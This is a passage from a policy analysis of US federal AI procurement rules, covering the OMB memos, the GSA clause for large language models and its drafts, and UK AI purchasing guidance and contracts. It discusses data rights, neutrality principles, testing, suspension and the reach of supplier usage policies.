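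| Biometric systems | Contracts should cover lawful training data, accuracy across groups, independent testing and detailed logs | A promised "playbook", and high-impact status for some uses |
| Notice and appeal | Contracts must secure whatever the agency needs from the supplier to tell people about adverse AI decisions and handle appeals | Agencies must offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate" |
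| Discrimination testing | Where appropriate, contracts must require the supplier's test results | No equivalent supplier duty; the agency's own impact assessment covers unlawful discrimination |
| Disclosure of test results | Contracts must not stop the agency from disclosing them | Contracts must not stop the agency from disclosing them internally |
| New AI features | Officials should require notice | Officials should consider requiring notice |
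| Generative AI for general use across an agency | Contracts must require labels on realistic synthetic media, records of adversarial testing and steps against illegal output | No equivalent terms |

The loss of the incident reporting requirement matters most. An agency can now follow M-25-22 in full and sign a contract that doesn't require the supplier to report a serious failure, though it may still add its own 72-hour reporting term. The 2024 version made officials raise incident reporting with every supplier of a system that affected rights or safety. However, it let each agency decide what counted as serious, and its alternative deadline of "a timely manner" was open to argument.

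The biometric terms were recommendations, so removing them took away more detail than legal force. One was that a face-recognition system have an adjustable similarity threshold, a score below which it returns no match. Without a threshold, the system may give an investigator the closest match it finds, even a poor one, and an innocent person can become a suspect. Another was to send face-recognition products to the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing. Officials who want these terms can still copy them from the withdrawn memo.

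Under the new disclosure wording, a supplier can use the contract to stop an agency from publishing poor test results, as long as others in the government can still see them. The old wording did not allow this.

### The rules for high-impact uses

Most of the remaining protections for the public are in M-25-21, which M-25-22 brings into contracts by reference. M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, health or safety. It presumes that some uses meet this test, including detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects, monitoring social media for law enforcement and screening foreign nationals who seek entry.

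For these uses an agency must:

- test the system before deployment and prepare a plan for its risks;
- complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system;
- monitor it for harm after deployment;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
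- offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

An agency that could not meet these requirements had to stop using the system safely. The deadline for documenting compliance was 3 April 2026.

These duties fall on the agency, and the supplier is involved only where the agency needs its help. M-25-21 allows for suppliers that give very little help. An agency without access to the code, model or data may test the AI by sending it queries and observing the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and receiving the results.

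The list also omits the duty to tell people when AI contributed to a decision, which the 2024 rules had required for adverse decisions. Someone refused a benefit would normally still receive a refusal letter and could use the ordinary appeal, but might not know to ask whether software had misread their file.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance because it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary where the law and government policy allow. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. An agency can also decide that a listed use is not high-impact, on the grounds that the AI's output was only one input to an official's decision. So almost all the people who check compliance work inside the government, many of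 them for the agency that wants to use the system.

Outsiders depend on the inventories of AI uses that most agencies must publish each year. Merve Hickok has pressed OMB on these disclosures for years through the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) reports that agencies listed 2,133 uses at the start of 2025, not counting those of the military and intelligence services. Agencies published no inventories by the next deadline, in November 2025. By March 2026 some had posted updates, but the combined list was still incomplete.

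### Why surveillance and weapons mostly fall outside

M-25-22 does not apply to the intelligence community, which includes the CIA, the National Security Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed forces. It also does not apply to AI that an agency buys as a component of a national security system. By statute, national security systems include those that involve intelligence work, the command of military forces or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, but not routine business software such as payroll.

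The memo also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them. The product must be widely available to the public and have substantial uses apart from AI, so a word processor that corrects grammar is exempt, while one that an agency buys mainly for its AI is probably not. The memo also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally for work that does not require it. For example, the memo's terms would not apply to a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot, although agencies must consider whether to make bidders disclose such use.

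The memo does not cover foreign intelligence collection, because it excludes both the agencies that do it and the systems they use. It does cover some domestic surveillance. If a civilian police agency buys face recognition or a tool that tracks people's locations, both 2025 memos normally apply and the use is presumed high-impact. The agency must then test, assess and monitor the tool, but it does not have to limit whom it watches, and the supplier gains no right to object.

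M-25-21's list of high-impact uses includes attacks and active defence that could seriously injure people. But the memo excludes national security systems, so this entry can cover very few of the weapons a reader would expect. For the excluded weapons, the memo refers officials to other policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also sets its own contract terms on military use, including under a January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that calls for an "any lawful use" term.

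### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. OMB carried it out that December with M-26-04, which concerns the content of a model's answers. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to put two principles into every new solicitation or order for a large language model:

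- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies should add the principles to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. National security systems are again exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

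Every supplier has to provide an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data (often called a model card), user guidance, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough for these reports. Large developers already publish most of this.

An agency may ask for more information when the planned use calls for it, for example in a chatbot that serves the public. It can request the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results and methods of the supplier's bias tests. It can also ask what training took place abroad and what the supplier changed to comply with foreign regulation, which could include the EU AI Act. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. A reseller may have little of this information,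 and Vought concedes that getting it will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

Agencies should state in the contract that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate for default if a supplier refuses to correct an identified violation. A supplier whose AI gives a slanted answer would normally risk losing the contract only if it refused to fix the problem. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, because a false statement can support a suit only if it is material. A supplier that knowingly misdescribed its bias tests to get paid could face such a suit.

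Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the memo as relatively limited, because it bans no particular model and mainly requires suppliers to disclose how they build, train and modify their products. This is accurate for the evidence requirements but slightly understates the contract requirement, because an agency that follows the memo also gains a ground for terminating the contract.

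### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Critics object that a contract cannot enforce a standard nobody can measure. In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC and three other organisations asked the General Services Administration to drop the "ill-defined" principles from its draft clause for language models (EPIC, 2026). Hickok argues that bias is inherent in a model's data and design, and that language models have no mechanism for determining what is true.

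She overstates the point about truth. An agency can ask a model questions with known answers and count the errors, and it can check whether the model expresses uncertainty when the records conflict. Neutrality is harder to test because there are no known correct answers to compare against.

M-26-04 gives agencies evidence to examine rather than a defined neutrality score, and its main example is testing with prompt pairs. A tester might ask a model for the best case for raising the minimum wage and then for the best case against it, and compare the length, the warnings and any refusals. Repeating this over hundreds of topics can reveal a consistent tilt. The memo also applies the neutrality principle only to judgments that developers build in on purpose, and it limits termination to suppliers that refuse to correct a problem.

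This makes the duty workable as a rule about disclosure and repair, but it does not settle how large a difference counts as bias. Equal treatment can also conflict with truth-seeking. If one party's claim about crime figures is correct and its rival's is false, an accurate model will treat the two claims differently. Officials will have to judge such cases, and they answer to a president who has his own views about which answers are biased.

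Hickok's practical objections are stronger. Suppliers choose and run most of the tests, and the memo sets no minimum level of detail for a model card. The largest suppliers already had contracts when the memo came out. Her example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, whose outputs had included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points of Holocaust deniers. Her group and others warned OMB that buying Grok violated the president's order. The government still kept expanding its use of Grok, under an 18-month deal from September 2025 at $0.42 per agency.

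Two of her criticisms need qualifying. She argues that complaints will reach only the supplier, but agencies must also set up their own process for staff to report violations. M-26-04 does not require independent evaluation, but it supplements M-25-22, whose testing term still applies to the language models that M-25-22 covers.

### From memo to clause

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a complete clause and orders them to use it at once. Under the clause, the supplier must:

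- test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, and provide summary results on request;
- check compliance again every year;
- give advance written notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety;
- run a channel for reports of bad output, and summarise the reports on request;
- fix systematic bias that the government identifies, at no extra cost.

If the department reasonably finds a material breach, it sends the supplier a written notice and sets a deadline for fixing the breach. A supplier that misses the deadline may lose payment for the affected work, have functions of its system suspended, receive a poor performance record or have its contract terminated.

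This goes beyond the White House memos in several respects. It requires notice of changes, whereas M-25-22 only suggests notice of new features. Its demographic tests restore some of M-24-18's requirements on discrimination. Its neutrality duty is also broader than OMB's, because it forbids a model to favour a viewpoint systematically by default, even if no one intended it. But the reporting channel has no deadline, so the supplier does not have to volunteer news of a serious failure.

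The supplier must test against "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves unclear whether the supplier or the government writes the tests. The clause also binds subcontractors at every tier, which seems to conflict with the federal rule against imposing unlisted clauses on commercial suppliers.

The letter's coverage is narrower than OMB's. It applies where AI is a predominant function of the purchase and suggests that office software with minor AI features may be exempt, although under M-26-04 agencies also request information about models inside other products. For now, the letter also excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run the national laboratories.

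The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October 2026, seven months after the deadline. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, told the military services and defence agencies that compliance was mandatory. He supplied three templates: a form for choosing how much evidence to demand, wording on what bidders must submit, and contract language. Each service or agency may adapt them to the context and risk of the purchase.

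Harper describes the contract language as text for the statement of work. That placement could weaken it, because a statement of work may rank below the supplier's licence. A licence term allowing the developer to change the model at any time could then override a conflicting promise about neutrality.

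## The General Services Administration's clause for large language models

While other agencies were writing their own contract terms based on the White House memos, the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote one clause for the contracts it runs for the whole government. It published three versions of the clause, 552.239-7001, in 2026. The draft of 6 March would have let the government use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's policies. GSA dropped both terms in the draft of 17 June. The final version took effect on 19 October and deals mostly with the government's data and its rights to test a model and stop using it.

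### How the clause came into force

GSA first proposed the clause in Refresh 31, an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. The clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was nine pages long, and suppliers had two weeks to comment. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), GSA extended the deadline to 3 April one day before the original deadline. It also removed the clause from Refresh 31.

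GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by August. It issued the final text as a class deviation around 1 October.

The deviation is part of memo RGO-2026-01, which GSA issued in January and has since extended. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, tells the agency's buyers in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* to follow the new text instead of the codified regulation. New contracts must include changes from their effective date, but contracting officers decide whether to add them to existing contracts and open solicitations. Koses promises a full comment period before the deviations become permanent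 rules. GSA does not expect to publish marked-up changes and encourages readers to compare the old and new texts with AI tools.

GSA set 6 November 2026 as the date for adding the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule through Refresh 34. A refresh changes existing Schedule contracts through a mass modification. A Schedule contract from before October does not contain the clause until that modification or an individual amendment adds it, even if agencies are already ordering AI under the contract.

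### Three versions compared

In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, compared the first two drafts. The main accounts of the final version are Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* and Will's (2026) *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, in the trade publication FedScoop.

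| Point | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The contractor supplies or uses AI under the contract | A language model processes government data, with two exceptions | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, and its data goes through the model |
| Licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of work in the contract | No reported change |
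| Refusals based on supplier policy | Banned | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise use of models under US jurisdiction and control | Foreign-control rules, which need not flow down to fully open models and open-source components |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | The contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
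| Companies down the chain | The main contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Reporting breaches of the clause | No duty | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
| Suspension of use | Until performance issues are fixed | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap that the contracting officer fills in | 25% of the affected order |

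The June exceptions covered models embedded in common products, such as word processors, and models incidental to the main purpose of a contract. A consultancy that used a chatbot to summarise an agency's files could still have fallen under the clause. The final version does not cover a contractor's internal tools unless the government receives or accesses them, or the contracting officer decides otherwise. It expressly covers document and productivity tools that use a language model, so a tool that drafts letters for agency staff is now covered.

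### Who owns the data, and who may look at it

Under both drafts, the government owned its staff's inputs to the model, the model's outputs, and any customisation the contractor built for the government. The contractor could not use government data to train or improve AI models for other customers, or to guide its own sales and strategy. The training ban in the White House's M-25-22 is narrower and covers only publicly or commercially available AI. At the end of the contract, the contractor had to delete the data, including backups, and certify the deletion.

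Suppliers objected most to the government's ownership of outputs. The June draft gave the government ownership of an output "regardless of whether such output incorporates or is derived from Background Data". Background Data meant the contractor's own material. If a legal publisher sold an agency a chatbot that answered questions from the publisher's commentaries, and an answer reproduced two pages of commentary, the government would arguably have owned those pages. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry association, warned that the draft could transfer contractors' existing property to the government without payment. The coalition also pointed out that the definition of Background Data left out anything a contractor developed independently after signing.

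GSA fixed both problems in the final definitions. Background data includes material that a contractor developed independently of the contract. Outputs exclude the underlying background data and other companies' proprietary data, so the publisher keeps the rights to its commentary.

Records of use are harder to classify. A log may contain no government document and still reveal what an agency is doing. If an antitrust office sends a model 4,000 questions about one airline in a week, anyone with the logs can guess that an investigation has started. Both drafts mentioned "government usage context" without defining it. At the July listening session, Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, proposed asking whether the information comes from government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether the records together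 could reveal this even if no single record does. GSA's final definition is very close to her test.

The drafts also restricted who at the supplier could look at the data. In March GSA asked for "eyes off" handling, with human access logged and allowed only where strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. The June text called for automated processing "without human content review" in normal operation. The coalition asked whether this ruled out review for safety, abuse or quality, which the draft did not address. The final version allows companies that provide hosting, support, security and similar services to see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Investigating possible misuse might count as security, but a supplier that relies on such reviews would be wise to get written confirmation.

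### Foreign components and companies down the chain

The March ban on foreign AI covered "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Taken literally, it would have excluded a system built in California that used an open-source library from Germany. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) told GSA that even American developers rely on staff, data and open-source code from abroad. In June GSA replaced the ban with a duty to maximise use of models under American jurisdiction and control. Contractors could use incidental foreign components, such as published research, if they created no security risk or foreign control.

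The drafts also required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of the award, whether anyone had modified a model to comply with foreign rules, presumably including the EU AI Act. The coalition replied that commercial developers do not usually give their customers that information.

It was one example of the main contractor's wider lack of control over the developer. In March GSA made the main contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the system. In June it separated developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote a supplementary clause for each. A contractor could show compliance by passing the duties on or getting a signed attestation from each company. The coalition thought neither would work, because large developers sell on fixed terms and don't sign attestations for individual contracts. BSA, a software industry group, complained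 that GSA had not recognised that contractors can't "flow up" duties to developers.

Open models made the problem worse. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) describes objections from Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft, which all worried about models published by others. Nvidia pointed out that a publisher of free model weights might never see government data or deal with the government. If the clause gave that publisher duties it could not perform, agencies would lose access to the model. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to being held responsible for systems it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

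Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this. GSA dropped the four roles, and duties now flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the model. A company that only publishes weights is therefore unlikely to count as a subcontractor. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet the companies that do count, and can rely on attestations and a record of its checks.

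The exception to the foreign-control rules is narrower than Nvidia wanted. It covers open-source components and "fully open" models, whose publishers release the architecture, weights, code and data. It does not cover models released with weights alone, the subject of a July letter signed by Nvidia and more than 230 other companies. Few developers publish their training data, so the exception will probably help universities and non-profit laboratories more than the companies behind the best-known open-weight models.

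Palantir got less of what it wanted, since the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and GSA went ahead without waiting for a formal rule. The clause binds only GSA's own buyers, but other agencies order through GSA's contracts, so a supplier has to accept it or find another way to reach its customers. Some companies told GSA they might look for another way.

### Neutrality, tightened and then mostly removed

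The March draft's neutrality terms required "commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful, neutral and free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". In June GSA removed the example, but it also made the duty stricter by dropping the wording about efforts and requiring the contractor to ensure compliance. The June text listed ways a developer might embed partisan judgments, including through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

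The coalition objected on practical grounds that no language model is truthful every time, so a duty to be truthful would put every supplier in breach from the first day. It also objected that a company that had configured someone else's model correctly could still be liable for how the developer had trained it.

The final clause asks for "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model so that it answers factual questions, prioritises accuracy and acknowledges uncertainty. It no longer bans embedding partisan judgments. Tillipman reacted with "Hallelujah", according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

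Civil liberties groups were relieved but more guarded. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Upturn had joined EPIC in a letter that called the neutrality requirements a key concern. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and ask suppliers for documents on how they test for bias. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT called the final version a better balance, but he thought an official might still use the wording about accuracy and objectivity to "force the hand of a vendor".

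He is probably right that the risk is smaller. A supplier can show reasonable efforts with test results and a record of corrections, while nobody could have proved that a model was free of dogma. But the White House's M-26-04 still directs agencies to include its two neutrality principles in their orders, so a supplier may still find the deleted wording in the ordering agency's own terms.

### What the supplier must report, and what the government may do

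The contractor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The June draft covered "any known non-adherence", which the coalition said would flood officials with notices about trivial paperwork. The narrower duty is still unusual because it requires a contractor to report its own breach. It also lets the contractor judge what is material. A contractor would have to report that it had used government prompts to train its public chatbot, but probably not that it had filed a disclosure two days late.

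Both drafts separately required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours, give daily updates until they resolved the incident, and preserve logs for 90 days. The drafts took their definition of an incident from a federal cybersecurity statute. That definition would cover hackers reading an agency's prompts, but normally not a chatbot misinforming a thousand veterans about their pensions. The coalition asked GSA to define AI-specific incidents as a separate category with its own criteria, partly so that its members would not have to file several reports on the same event.

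The supplier has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the model's answers less truthful or its performance worse. In the drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. A reseller that runs no tests of its own may not identify a change until the developer publishes release notes. The rule also covers only deterioration, so it does not apply if a model has treated one group of applicants worse since the first day of the contract.

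**Testing.** The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Under the March draft, it could run these tests at any time, on the live system as configured for its own staff, with tools the contractor had to provide. It could keep its test questions secret. The June draft added that the government must reveal its methods if it relied on a finding of bias to take action against the contractor.

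The clause also covers the replacement of a model. The March draft required the contractor to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to both the old and new models for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The blogger Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies copy the final clause's combination of notice, access to the new model and testing by the buyer. With access as well as notice, a benefits office could check a new chatbot model's answers before the switch.

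Both drafts allowed the government to suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final version reads, "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." An agency no longer needs to identify a performance problem or say when the suspension will end. This is probably the clause's most useful power for the public, because officials can take a harmful system offline the same day instead of waiting for a cure notice to expire. But the decision is entirely the agency's, and it might keep a bad system running because it has no replacement.

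If the government terminates for cause, the supplier may owe the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the affected order. The March draft had no limit. The June draft added a cap but left the percentage blank, so bidders could not price the risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination.

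On a $2 million order, the supplier would owe at most $500,000. But GSA has arranged for agencies to buy some leading models at nominal prices, such as Grok for $0.42 per agency. If an order at that price contained the clause, the clause, read literally, would cap the supplier's liability at about ten cents, even if replacing the system took months of staff time. The cap works only when an order's price bears some relation to the cost of removing the product.

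### Does the clause override a usage policy?

The March draft combined an irrevocable licence for any lawful purpose with a ban on refusals based on the supplier's "discretionary policies", and the words "this clause controls" gave it priority over conflicting terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* told contractors that it overrode vendors' safety policies. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* notes that the draft departed from about a decade of GSA efforts to accommodate commercial software terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that the draft came out soon after the government had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in a dispute over a similar term.

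The override did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. They would have had to remove a filter that blocked lawful requests, but could probably have kept a refusal trained into the model. The parties to an individual order could agree to revise the licence, but the June draft removed that option and required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

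In June, GSA deleted the broad licence and the refusal ban, and the Professional Services Council welcomed the change as a narrower grant (PSC, 2026). Will reports no further change to the licence in the final version. But GSA kept the order-of-precedence term. In June it again placed the clause in the schedule of supplies and services, the highest-ranking part of a federal commercial contract, above "conflicting provisions in the Contractor's policies, requirements, terms, conditions, or commercial agreements". The final term also names terms of service and click-wrap and browse-wrap agreements, which a customer accepts by clicking a button or using a website. Many usage policies reach customers this way.

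The clause's effect depends on what "conflicting" means. For example, an immigration agency might order a language model through GSA when the developer's usage policy forbids tracking individuals without their consent.

On a narrow reading, the policy still applies. The order of precedence matters only when two terms conflict, and nothing in the clause now gives the government a right to every lawful use. The June licence covers only the contract's purposes and the commercially available features needed to fulfil them. If the commercial product won't compile profiles of people, the agency has bought it with that limit. The drafting history also supports this reading, because GSA removed an express override after suppliers complained.

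On a broad reading, the clause overrides the policy whenever the order describes a use the policy forbids. Suppose the statement of work calls for analysis of named people's social media posts. The licence in the clause then covers a use that the policy prohibits, and the clause prevails because it ranks first and lists "policies" among the things it overrides. An agency could even define the purpose of an order as "any lawful Government purpose" and get back most of the March licence.

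Where the order doesn't mention a use, the narrow reading is better. An agency that bought a model to summarise correspondence has no licence to track people with it, so the precedence term has nothing to enforce. Where the order does specify the use, the broad reading fits the wording better, at least for the written policy. A technical block is easier to defend, because the licence covers only features that the supplier sells commercially and GSA has removed the ban on refusals. Wiley notes a limit on what the final clause replaces, which a supplier would also want to invoke.

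A supplier can avoid the argument by writing its limits into the order. Leaving the question to a court would be risky. American courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but they generally expect a bidder who sees an obvious ambiguity in a government contract to ask about it before signing. After two rounds of public comments, few AI suppliers could claim they were unaware of this ambiguity. The coalition had asked GSA to limit the override to the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data, which would have removed most of the doubt.

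Other paragraphs of the clause may weaken a developer's usage policy without changing its wording. If a developer enforces its policy by having staff read flagged conversations, the data rules could prevent them from reading government conversations. The policy's ban on tracking would still apply, but nobody at the company could see a breach. An agency annoyed by refusals can also suspend the model and order another one, without having to argue that the clause takes precedence over the policy.

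Resellers face a different difficulty because the precedence term binds a developer only if the developer has accepted the clause, for instance as a subcontractor. A developer that has not accepted it can still enforce its policy against the reseller and cut off access, and the reseller would have to explain to the government why the service had stopped. The coalition asked for a safe harbour for contractors in that position. Under the final version, a reseller can at least cite its "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing the developer.

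### People on the other side of the system

The clause protects the government as a customer. Personal information that an official enters into the model counts as government data, so the ban on commercial reuse also protects the person the information describes. But the government owns the data, and the clause gives that person no right to see it, correct it or object to its use.

The drafts did not require anyone to tell people that a language model had helped decide their case, and they provided no right of appeal. None of the final changes described by Wiley and Will adds either protection. The agency's own duties under the White House memos may cover some of this for high-impact uses, and the drafts required suppliers to disclose known biases and any other information the agency needed for an impact assessment. They also required the system to summarise the steps between a question and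 its answer. A caseworker could use that summary to explain a refusal to the person concerned, but neither draft required anyone to show it to them.

Reports go to the contracting officer. If a supplier reports that last week's update made its model less accurate about disability benefits, the agency can suspend the model the same day. To help people who have already received wrong answers, the agency would have to identify them and reopen their cases, which the clause leaves to its discretion.

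## The United Kingdom's guidance and standard contract terms

The United Kingdom appears to have no counterpart to the GSA clause. Central government buys AI under general contracts for goods and services, and separately advises officials on what to consider when a purchase involves AI. The advice covers bias, transparency and the supplier's use of data, but puts no duty on suppliers. The contracts bind suppliers, but were written mostly for ordinary software and outsourcing.

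### Advice to officials

The Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) is the oldest advice still in use. It came from a World Economic Forum project and guides central government departments through a purchase, from checking their data to planning for the end of the contract. In February 2025, the Government Digital Service published the AI Playbook, a broader handbook for civil servants. One of its ten principles is to involve commercial staff from the start.

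A third document, the Digital, Data and Technology Playbook, has a part on AI and carries more weight inside government. According to Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer's Guidance*, departments must follow it on a "comply or explain" basis. They have to give reasons if they depart from it, but it does not bind suppliers.

The UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement policy note for central departments and their agencies, is the closest thing to a rule on buying AI. Much of it concerns bidders who use chatbots to write their tenders. Where a supplier is likely to use AI in the service itself, officials "may wish to require suppliers to declare this". The note includes a sample question for this, which officials should not score or take into account when they assess the tender, though they may write and score other questions about AI.

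The note's main example is a video-conferencing system that transcribes meetings. Departments "will likely want" terms that stop the supplier from training AI on the recordings without written approval. The note contains no such term, so each department has to draft one or find one in its standard contract.

An answer to the sample question can still gain legal force. In the version of the standard contract for large services that the housing ministry (MHCLG) issued in November 2025, the supplier warrants that its written statements during the procurement remain true. A bidder that falsely denied using AI in its service would be in breach once it signed. The warranty probably doesn't cover AI that the supplier adds a year later, because the supplier gives the warranty at signature and repeats it only when the contract takes effect.

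The Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025, does bind public buyers. It governs how they choose suppliers, what they publish and when they may end a contract, and it has no special rules for AI. It also doesn't apply to purchases through systems that the government set up under the earlier law. One of these is the government's main AI purchasing system, which the central purchasing body has extended to 23 February 2029, as GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* records. (GCA is the Government Commercial Agency, the name Crown Commercial Service took in April 2026.)

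| Document | Whom it directs or binds | What a supplier owes because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for AI Procurement and AI Playbook | Nobody; they are advice | Nothing |
| Digital, Data and Technology Playbook | Central government, on a comply-or-explain basis | Nothing |
| PPN 017 | Central government buyers | Nothing, unless the buyer asks for disclosure |
| Procurement Act 2023 | Most public buyers | Nothing specific to AI |
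| Data ethics letter for the AI purchasing system | Suppliers that sign it | A promise about which contracts they bid for |
| Standard contracts | Buyer and supplier, after signature | Whatever the signed text contains |

### A signed contract for medical AI

Under the AI purchasing system, RM6200, a public body filters a list of approved suppliers, runs a competition among those that match, and signs an order on standard terms. Suppliers also sign a data ethics letter, the UK Government's *RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Dynamic Purchasing System* (2020). The letter lists what a supplier "should" do, such as describing how it will reduce bias and how much people will decide at critical points. The firm promise is narrower and applies only when the buyer has stated that a purchase has an ethical dimension. The supplier then promises to bid only if it is willing to deliver that dimension as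 well as the technical one.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2023) is an order signed under this system. The department hired Faculty, a London AI company, to build a platform from which NHS radiology departments could run AI tools that analyse medical images. The order ran for 18 months from September 2023.

Its order-of-precedence term is far better for the buyer than the one in Wisconsin's order for Google's services. The order form and its special terms come first, followed by the standard definitions, schedules and core terms. Faculty's tender ranks last, except where the department decides that the tender offers it a better commercial deal. The list is followed by a sentence that would have helped Wisconsin: "No other Supplier terms are part of the Order Contract." A usage policy on the supplier's website would therefore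 have no contractual force unless the parties wrote it into the order. A supplier that wanted to forbid the use of its system for immigration enforcement, for example, would have to raise this before signing.

The imaging tools come from other companies, which the buyer appoints. Under the special terms, a default by one of these vendors counts as a default on the buyer's side, unless the vendor was acting as a data processor under Faculty. So if an imaging tool misses tumours, the department would normally have to pursue that tool's vendor under a separate contract. This is fair to Faculty, which did not choose the tools, but it means the contract for the "AI platform" gives the department little protection against bad AI on the platform.

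Data protection has its own liability cap, the greater of £5 million and 150% of the estimated yearly charges. Clinical and statistical errors have no separate cap, and the parties marked "not applicable" for service credits, the usual price reductions for poor performance. Patients cannot enforce any of the terms, because the order excludes third parties' rights under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act, except for certain subcontractors' rights to use intellectual property. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis could still sue for negligence.

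### What an auditor may look at

The framework's definition of an audit lists eleven purposes. Seven concern money, including the charges and the supplier's costs, accounts and financial stability. Others cover management information and facts the buyer needs for Parliament or the courts. None mentions a system's accuracy or bias.

Two of the audit purposes might still cover a model's behaviour. An auditor may verify that the supplier and each subcontractor comply with the law, and may investigate suspected breaches of a group of clauses that includes the one on equality. If staff noticed that a triage tool was sending women to the back of the queue, the buyer could use either power to investigate, and may appoint an outside specialist to do it. But unequal results are not always unlawful, and a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone may break no law.

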